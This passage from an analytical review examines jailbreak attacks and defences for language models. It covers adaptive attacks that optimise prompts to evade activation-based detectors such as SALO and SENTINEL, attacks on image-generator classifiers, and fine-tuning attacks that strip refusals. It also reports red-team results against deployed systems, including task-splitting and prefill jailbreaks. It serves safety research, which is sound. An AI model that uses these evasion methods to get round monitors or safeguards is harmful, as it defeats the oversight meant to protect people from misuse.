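Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, provide some support for the first two steps. They used 40 pairs of requests that differed only in the harmful word, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. They copied activations from the harmful request into the model's processing of the harmless one and checked whether the model then refused. Copying worked best in the middle layers, at the tokens just after the harmful word. In a further test of 160 pairs on Llama 3.2 3B, copying at that point caused refusal more than 60 per cent of the time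 at best, compared with about 30 per cent at the end of the prompt.

These models process text from left to right, so the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix can change the activations at the end of the prompt, but not those at the words of the request before it. Hu and colleagues built a detector called SALO to exploit this. It is a small separate network that takes in the activations of about ten middle layers at every token and keeps the strongest response to each pattern it has learned, wherever in the prompt that occurs.

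With its threshold set to flag 10 per cent of a collection of harmless requests designed to sound dangerous, SALO caught 88.3 per cent of ordinary GCG attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B and 85.4 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. A simpler detector, which measured a refusal direction at the last token only, caught none on Qwen and 0.4 per cent on Llama. It also missed half of the undisguised harmful requests on Qwen and 87 per cent on Llama, so it was poor even without an attack. Still, its drop from catching 50 per cent to catching none on Qwen fits the idea that a suffix hides the harm at the end of the prompt but leaves it visible earlier.

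### The adaptive attack on SALO

Hu and colleagues then gave an attacker full access to Qwen 2.5 7B and to SALO. The attacker used GCG to minimise the behaviour loss plus five times SALO's output, which lies between 0 and 1. They tested 70 harmful requests, with 50 steps per request and 512 candidates per step. The total of 25,600 candidates per request is a tenth of GCG's default.

SALO's detection rate fell from 98.6 per cent against ordinary GCG to 84.3 per cent against the adaptive attack. The share of prompts that produced harmful answers, detected or not, fell from 25.7 to 7 per cent. Harmful answers that escaped detection stayed at 1.4 per cent, or one prompt in 70. In one failed attempt, the model responded to a request about manipulating financial markets as if it were a muddled question about a programming tool. Hu and colleagues conclude that the signal is "inextricably entangled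 with malicious intent".

The percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of prompts:

| Outcome | Ordinary GCG (weight 0) | Adaptive GCG (weight 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, harmful answer | 17 | 4 |
| Caught, no harmful answer | 52 | 55 |
| Not caught, harmful answer | 1 | 1 |
| Not caught, no harmful answer | 0 | 10 |

The attack seems to have become worse at obtaining harmful answers whether or not it evaded SALO. Of the 59 prompts that SALO still caught, only 4 (7 per cent) produced a harmful answer, compared with 25 per cent under ordinary GCG. Among the 11 that escaped, the rate was 9 per cent. The numbers are small, but they suggest that evading SALO wasn't what spoiled the requests, because otherwise the prompts it caught should have kept their harmful meaning.

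The weight on evasion is a likely cause. A search that weights one goal too heavily neglects the other, as in the earlier example of two candidates. This search also kept rewarding evasion after a prompt had already passed. A SALO score of 0.18 counted as safe, but lowering it to 0.06 still improved the attack's total by 0.6, as much as making the wanted opening 1.8 times as likely. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their attack on the reset token by dropping the penalty once the token was improbable enough. Hu and colleagues tried only weights of 0 and 5, and adapted only GCG.

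The 11 prompts that escaped detection are also evidence against the third step of the argument. Because the suffix came after the request, it did not change the activations at the request's own words. SALO's score fell anyway, so the suffix must have lowered it in some other way, perhaps by adding patterns that SALO associates with harmless text.

SALO's left-to-right protection covers only text that follows the request, so an attacker who rewrites the request, or puts other text in front of it, can change the activations that SALO relies on. SALO caught at least 98.8 per cent of AutoDAN's attacks on each of the three models tested, but those attacks weren't designed to evade it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that SALO may also miss encoded requests that the model doesn't recognise as harmful.

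### Staying on topic without being recognised

*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SENTINEL, a defence that examines the answer as well as the request. A useful answer has to address what the attacker wants, however elaborately the request is disguised. Every ten tokens, for up to ten checks, SENTINEL selects the parts of the prompt and the unfinished answer that are close in meaning, and measures how strongly those parts alone activate the refusal direction. If the result is more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless text, SENTINEL stops the answer.

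On Vicuna 7B, with 300 requests per attack, SENTINEL reduced the success rate of ordinary GCG from 81.7 to 6 per cent and that of AutoDAN from 84.7 to 2.7 per cent. The adaptive attacker had full access to the model and could optimise 20 input vectors directly. Its objective gave equal weight to the behaviour loss and to a term that pushed the words of the real request below irrelevant words in SENTINEL's ranking. Chen, Wang and colleagues adapted GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz (which mutates jailbreak templates) in this way.

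They tried two versions of the behaviour loss. The first rewarded only an agreeable opening. It disrupted the ranking as intended, but the model's answers were often off topic or gibberish, and the attacks succeeded 3 to 6.7 per cent of the time. The second also rewarded naming the harmful task at the start of the answer. This kept the answer on topic, but SENTINEL identified the real request almost perfectly, and the attacks succeeded 4.3 to 5.3 per cent of the time.

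Each of these two results has a simpler explanation than a dilemma for the attacker. The first objective didn't reward staying on topic, so it isn't surprising that the answers drifted. In the second, the ranking term had almost no effect at the one weight tried, and a larger weight might have produced a compromise. The paper doesn't state how many steps these searches ran. The attacker also never targeted the final score that determines whether the answer is stopped.

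Adapted GCG succeeded less often than ordinary GCG against the same defence, at 3 and 4.3 per cent compared with 6 per cent. As in the tests of D-STT, this suggests that the adaptive attack was weak. Adapting AutoDAN raised its success rate from 2.7 to as much as 6.7 per cent, which is still low but shows that knowledge of the defence could help.

### Image generators

Researchers working on image generators have tested a range of weights. These generators convert a prompt into a list of vectors, one per token, and then use the vectors to guide the picture they draw. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier to judge a prompt from the vector at its end token, which gathers information from the whole prompt.

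They attacked SafeGuider on Stable Diffusion 1.4, starting from a collection of adversarial prompts for sexual images. The attacker knew the defence and minimised

(1 − w) × L(x) + w × F(x)

where L falls as the prompt becomes more likely to produce the harmful image, F measures how unsafe the prompt looks to SafeGuider, and w runs from 0 to 1. With w at 0, 0.46 per cent of prompts both passed the classifier and produced a harmful image. The rate peaked at 1.84 per cent with w at 0.5. With w at 1, 7.34 per cent of prompts passed, but only 13.33 per cent of those produced harmful images, for an overall rate of 0.98 per cent.

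This is better evidence than the tests of SALO and SENTINEL, because the researchers varied the weight and counted only prompts that achieved both goals. Success rates were very low, but the best weight quadrupled the attacker's success, from what appears to be one prompt to four in a set of about 218. The tests used only one gradient-based method for optimising prompts, and the paper does not report the number of optimisation steps.

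Qi, Tang and colleagues also replaced only a harmful prompt's vector at the end token with one from a harmless prompt, which fooled the classifier. They don't count this as an attack because the altered vectors can't be converted back into a valid prompt. This defence differs from the argument about lost meaning. The generator uses all the vectors and the classifier reads only one, so the two could disagree. In that case, the system is protected by the difficulty of finding words that make them disagree.

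In *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026) found a much steeper trade-off. Their detector, HyPE, flags prompts whose vectors lie too far from those of harmless prompts. They attacked it with 1,000 prompts and ten rounds of search. HyPE caught 99 per cent of the harmful prompts when the search gave no weight to evasion, 80 per cent at a weight of 0.3, 35 per cent at 0.5 and 12 per cent at 1. The researchers argue that the prompts became less harmful as the weight rose, but they support this with examples rather than measurements.

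Maljkovic and colleagues also tried an attack that paraphrases prompts in other styles and is meant to preserve their meaning. HyPE normally missed about 1 per cent of prompts in one harmful collection, but it missed 27 to 32 per cent after paraphrasing, depending on how much of each prompt the attack rewrote. In a second collection, the share it missed rose from about 34 per cent to between 51 and 65. They didn't report how many of the paraphrased prompts still produced harmful images. If most did, this would be strong evidence that an attacker can avoid the detector and keep the meaning.

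### Telling lost meaning from a bad search

Any search with two goals involves a trade-off, even if the goals are unrelated. A suffix has a limited number of tokens, and those chosen to evade a detector aren't available for eliciting the answer. To separate this effect from real entanglement, a tester could run the same search as a control, with the same weight and budget, against a detector for something unrelated to harm, such as prompt style. If attack success fell just as much, the collapse would provide little evidence about harmful meaning. None of these four studies includes such a control.

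The evidence on reset tokens has the same problem. Many adaptive attempts ended with neither a reset nor a harmful answer. Lost meaning could explain this, but the search's stopping rule could explain it equally well.

Other results show that harmful meaning can sometimes be separated from the signal that triggers a defence. The embedding attack on Mistral by Xhonneux and colleagues obtained coherent harmful answers despite the red flag token. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that attackers could evade internal detectors while harmful output continued, although performance fell on a harder task. How much work this separation takes for a particular defence remains an open question.

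### Detection may be no easier than classification

Two theoretical results bear on how much that work could increase with better training. The first concerns whether recognising an attack is easier than resisting it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands changes of a given size can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes half that size.

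Suppose a detector withstands changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, meaning that it either labels any picture within that distance of an ordinary truck picture "truck" or rejects it. An attacker changes the truck picture by 4 levels, and the detector rejects the result. A defender can still classify the altered picture by searching all pictures within 4 levels of it for one that the detector accepts. Every picture in this search is within 8 levels of the original, so any accepted picture gets the label "truck". The search always succeeds because it includes the original, which the detector accepts.

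This search would take far too long for a neural network, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier. Tramèr offers it as a way to check whether a claim is plausible. At the time, the best classifiers correctly labelled about 79 per cent of small colour pictures under attacks of 4 levels. A detector said to be 90 per cent robust at 8 levels would therefore imply a large breakthrough in classification. Tramèr found that 12 of 14 published detectors implied results far beyond the best classifiers, although none of their designers had claimed one.

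The proof works for any measure of distance, including the number of changed tokens, but it applies only partly to language models. It assumes that every input within a given distance has the same correct label. This holds for slight changes to the pixels in a picture of a truck, but changing one word can turn a request about a bomb into one about a cake. Attackers also don't have to stay close to the original text, since a paraphrase can replace every word. If the task is to label requests as harmful or harmless, a flag for harmful requests is already a classifier, so there is no easier task to compare it with.

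Someone attacking an image classifier only needs a wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a truck, but someone attacking a language model has to avoid the intervention and still get a usable harmful answer. The argument about lost meaning depends on this extra requirement, so the long record of broken image detectors doesn't refute it.

### When a longer prompt brings out rare behaviour

The second result comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

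P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is P₋'s share before the model reads any prompt. A prompt shifts the shares towards whichever source was more likely to have produced it. Wolf and colleagues prove that for any α above zero, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as P₋.

The proof assumes that the two sources stay distinguishable. Each new sentence from the bad source must, on average, favour it over the good one by at least a fixed amount β, however long the text becomes. In a simplified version where every sentence counts equally, the odds of the bad source after n sentences are

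α / (1 − α) × e^(βn)

If α is 0.001 and β is 1, the bad source's share is about 52 per cent after seven sentences and 96 per cent after ten. If further training reduced α to one in a million, the attacker would need only about seven more sentences to reach the same shares, so in this model making bad behaviour rarer adds little to the attacker's work.

The softmax function never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a harmful answer without a reset or flag is always possible. But the theorem also requires a source that behaves badly in a consistent and recognisable way. To defeat a red flag token, that source would have to produce harmful answers without the flag. If training had attached the flag to nearly all the harmful text the model could write, a long prompt would bring out answers that were both harmful and flagged. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether an attacker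 can get harmful answers without the flag.

It also doesn't guarantee that the attack is practical. The prompt may be too long for the model to read, and in the proof's construction it consists of text showing bad behaviour, which a separate filter could recognise. Wolf and colleagues used this construction to make real LLaMA-family models misbehave, but they didn't study a hidden flag or reset token.

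## How the attacker's access changes the outcome

The theorem by Wolf and colleagues concerns an attacker who can only write prompts. Some attackers can also retrain the model, while others must use an interface that hides much of what the model produces. An intervention that is useless against attackers who can retrain the model may still be a serious obstacle to those limited to such an interface.

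### Attackers who hold the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also controls the software that runs it, so they can block a reset token or ignore a red flag token without searching for an input that suppresses the token. They can also retrain the model until it stops refusing.

Xander Davies leads a team that attacks AI models for the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), he estimated that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. He added that developers had made much less progress against attackers who can change the weights.

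Attackers can sometimes get past an open-weight model's refusals with little effort, even without changing the weights. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the non-profit research group FAR.AI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request, but three kinds of attack succeeded on 98 to 100 per cent of requests in every domain.

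| Attack | What the attacker controlled | Attacker's time | Overall success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for an earlier version | User's prompt | 15 minutes | 100 |
| False claim of special authority | User's prompt and system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6 |
| Prefilled answer | Both prompts and the start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6 |

All three attacks went through DeepSeek's official interface. The attack that needed the least access worked best, so disabling the prefilling feature would have made little difference. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

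The public jailbreak had circulated on social media for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new version. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that companies can usually fix a jailbreak in their own service once they learn of it. DeepSeek can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Defences meant to survive retraining

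Some researchers have tried to build models whose protections survive retraining. Most of their defences simulate supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers and then train the model to counteract it. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that such defences offer little protection against reinforcement learning, in which the attacker scores the model's own answers instead of supplying harmful ones. It also found that reinforcement learning damaged the model's general abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did.

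TokenBuncher removes the variety in a model's answers that reinforcement learning depends on. In one common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same request, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to its "advantage":

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here R is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the scores in the group. If every answer is a refusal with the same score, R equals the mean for all of them, so the attacker's training has nothing to reinforce.

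If a model complies with a harmful request 10 per cent of the time, a group of eight answers has a 57 per cent chance of including at least one that complies. If the model complies once in 10,000 times, the chance is 0.08 per cent.

Feng and colleagues measure variety by entropy:

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

where v ranges over the possible next tokens. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability. The defender uses reinforcement learning to reward low entropy on harmful requests. TokenBuncher also adds small random disturbances to the probabilities of unlikely tokens when the request is harmful. These hardly matter while the model refuses, but an attacker who shifts probability towards those tokens amplifies the disturbances, and the model's ability to carry out the harmful task collapses.

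Across three models and four reinforcement-learning methods, TokenBuncher lowered the harmfulness score after an attack by 52.4 per cent. Two earlier defences lowered it by 2.7 and 10.1 per cent. TokenBuncher reduced performance on ordinary tasks by 0.3 per cent.

Feng and colleagues also tested TokenBuncher against adaptive attackers who changed the training settings, used moderately different harmful requests, or rewarded higher entropy, and they report that it remained effective. For attackers who start with supervised fine-tuning, they combine TokenBuncher with a defence against such fine-tuning, because supervised examples supply the harmful answers directly. They also assume that the attacker can't afford to repeat a model's post-training from scratch, though some well-funded groups could.

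### Attackers who use a fine-tuning service

A company that sells fine-tuning keeps the weights and the software, but it lets customers supply training examples, which can weaken a learned response. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI paid a bounty for one report of such an attack and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability, but this doesn't show that either company fixed it.

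Providers screen uploaded data for openly harmful examples. Some now offer fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, where the customer doesn't have to upload any harmful answers, so there is less for a filter to detect. Feng and colleagues list such services from OpenAI, Amazon and Thinking Machines.

The provider still decides what happens during and after the training. It can add a red flag module once the customer has finished, or hold the probabilities of backtracking tokens in place. MetaDefense, by Jiang and Pan, instead has the fine-tuned model check itself. Before the model answers, the software asks it whether the request is harmful and compares the probabilities of the words "harmful" and "harmless". If "harmful" is more probable, the user gets a fixed refusal. Otherwise the model writes k tokens before the software asks the same question about the unfinished answer, where

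k = 32 × P(harmless)

A model that gives "harmless" a probability of 0.9 writes about 29 tokens before the next check, and one that gives it 0.55 writes about 18.

This design's weakness is that the customer has helped train the model that does the checking. In an early experiment, Jiang and Pan also tried a separate classifier, which a customer can't retrain. They tested it with three models and four ways of presenting harmful requests, including three disguises the classifier hadn't seen in training. The attack success rate was at most 1.1 per cent in 11 of the 12 combinations and 8.1 per cent in the other. They built the check into the main model to save memory, not because the separate classifier had performed badly.

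MetaDefense protects a model only while the provider runs it, because the provider's software supplies the question. Someone with the weights can run the model without the question.

### What an attacker loses with queries only

An attacker who can read probabilities gets a precise score for every prompt. If the provider returns only text, the attacker has to estimate that score by sending the same prompt many times. Suppose a change to a suffix raises the chance that the model complies from 1 to 2 per cent. An attacker who can read probabilities would see the improvement at once. With text alone, the attacker would need about 2,300 queries for each version of the suffix to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. At that rate, a search as long as GCG's would be impractical.

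Attackers can still get useful feedback from a model's replies, because they learn more from an evasive half-answer than from a flat refusal. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), users also learn when a classifier has blocked a request to Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models. Honest users need this information, but attackers can use it to see which attempts failed.

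Stripping special tokens from prompts prevents users from inserting a respond token or faking the end of their own message. Stripping them from answers hides whether the model produced a red flag token. If the provider only records flagged answers for later review, the attacker can't tell whether an attack avoided the flag or the provider will act on it later. Blocking the answer immediately reveals that some safeguard was triggered.

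If the provider disables prefilling, the attacker has to find a prompt that makes the model write an agreeable opening itself. Request limits restrict how long that search can run, and each failed attempt risks a ban. If every query carried a 2 per cent risk of suspension, an attacker would have about a 13 per cent chance of making 100 queries on one account without being suspended. Attackers can open more accounts, so a ban mostly adds expense and increases their chance of being identified.

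Providers can also treat suspicious accounts differently without banning them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its Astra model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher risk, and that its monitoring systems take in more context for those accounts. An attack developed on an ordinary account may therefore stop working once the provider considers that account higher risk.

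### When an attack on one model works on another

An attacker can avoid query limits by searching on an open-weight model, but the resulting attack must also work on the target. Adversarial suffixes often don't work on a second model, as the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues and those of Snare showed.

Attacks in ordinary language can transfer better, because different models may respond similarly to the same pretext. The DeepSeek jailbreak worked every time on the new version, but the two models share a developer and probably much of their training. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that transferred directly to leading commercial systems, but gives no success rates.

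Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) studied transfer on a larger scale in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into complete attacks. They expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly because companies block widely circulated ones, so they usually wrote new versions based on the same idea. Some techniques raised success across both vulnerable models and all the subjects tested, while others helped on only one model or subject. No combination transferred reliably to the two best-defended systems.

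### Tests of deployed systems in 2026

The leaderboard measures universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests without the attacker starting again for each one. Timm and colleagues counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques and 500 that an experienced attacker chose. The table gives the results for July 2026.

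| System | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing systems than for estimating what an attack would actually cost. For the last two systems, the figure is a statistical lower limit because the tests found no universal jailbreak.

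All the attacks were static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack in response to the target because these take far more resources to run, but they acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the strongest systems. The zero success counts therefore don't show whether an adaptive attack would work. They don't rule out successful static attacks either. Zero successes in 1,000 random draws is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so up to 300,000 of those could still work.

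The counts for the weaker systems are probably too low as well. On a human-labelled sample, the automated judge missed 23.6 per cent of successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of failures as successes. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76 per cent, just above the threshold.

Human attackers have done better against strong systems. In his 2025 talk, Davies said his team had broken every model it tried. One model took about ten minutes with an attack the team already knew. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort.

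In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the same team had recently got hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. Using static attacks, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's latest model about a month later. In February, the AI Security Institute had announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

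The time needed varies with the subject as much as with the model. Davies described one model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. On the leaderboard, the expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3, or more so, in the other four domains.

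Outside companies tested Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5.1, for longer, though only on cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and couldn't produce a complete working attack with Fable 5.1 alone. Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained useful information for 2 of 100 requests that could have a legitimate purpose and for none of 100 harmful ones.

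Trajectory Labs obtained working attacks in four sessions by splitting the task into harmless-looking parts and using a weaker model for the most dangerous steps. Fable 5.1 blocked requests that stated the real objective. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved comparable results unaided, but the card reports no test of this. If the company is right, the attacker gained little from these sessions. They still show that checking each request separately can miss a plan spread over several conversations.

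Companies and outsiders also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026, a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on sensitive topics. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't show a jailbreak, because a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. A tester who counts any prohibited answer would report a higher success rate for the same system than a tester who uses Anthropic's definition.

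### What the layers around the model contribute

A deployed system resists attacks through both the model's own refusals and the checks around it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check requests and answers against written rules about what is allowed. Anthropic first deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of protection with ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best systems to more than a year of work on such layers.

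The effect of the classifiers is unusually easy to see in Fable 5.1, because Anthropic also releases the same weights to approved users as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser. On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, the request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired consistently on all the cybersecurity tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on those tests.

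The two versions have identical weights, so training can't explain this difference. The model's own refusals had not improved either, since in tests without the added safeguards it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. However, the Firefox tests measured the model's capabilities, and nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. Running the same jailbreaks on both versions would directly measure how much protection the classifiers provide.

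OpenAI's figures suggest that the model itself plays a larger role. On the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent, a difference OpenAI attributes to new training techniques. Yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol as deployed, with its classifiers in place. The comparison is rough because the two sets of attacks were different, but given the model's 59 per cent refusal rate, much of its resistance as deployed probably comes from the checks around it.

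Better refusals still help when a classifier is present. Suppose a classifier stops 95 per cent of the harmful answers that the model would otherwise give, regardless of the attack. About 2 per cent of attempts would then succeed at GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate, and about 0.4 per cent at Astra's. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 87 per cent for Sol and 35 per cent for Astra. The chances of success would be higher if the prompts that suppress refusals also tended to mislead the classifier.

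Davies also found that more capable models were only slightly harder to break. In a competition his institute ran with Gray Swan, scores on a science test accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. He attributes the large gains in robustness to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training. This would explain why one model could take five hours to break on biology but ten minutes on other subjects. It also suggests that a determined attacker faces little more than the model's ordinary refusals outside the few subjects that companies guard most closely.

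Classifiers are also easier to update than the model they protect. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards were meant to stop it from looking for. The US government then placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Within three weeks, it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. That figure applies only to this technique, and an attacker who knew of the new classifier could look for another.

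The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. It says its cybersecurity classifiers block a large fraction of "low-risk dual use" requests, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find. Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but still more than Claude Opus 5. A fallback model makes false positives less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer.

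Outside researchers have rarely been able to test each layer separately. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built and attacked an open-source set of layered safeguards because few earlier studies had examined such systems.

Some of the newer layers read the main model's activations instead of its text. Timm and colleagues recommend such monitors, including linear probes, arguing that they are often harder to bypass than text filters because they use the model's own internal representation of the answer. They cite the second version of Constitutional Classifiers as an example. OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6. But the attacker's prompt can also change the activations these monitors read. A text classifier that reads only the answer avoids this problem, though it may miss an answer in a form it doesn't recognise.
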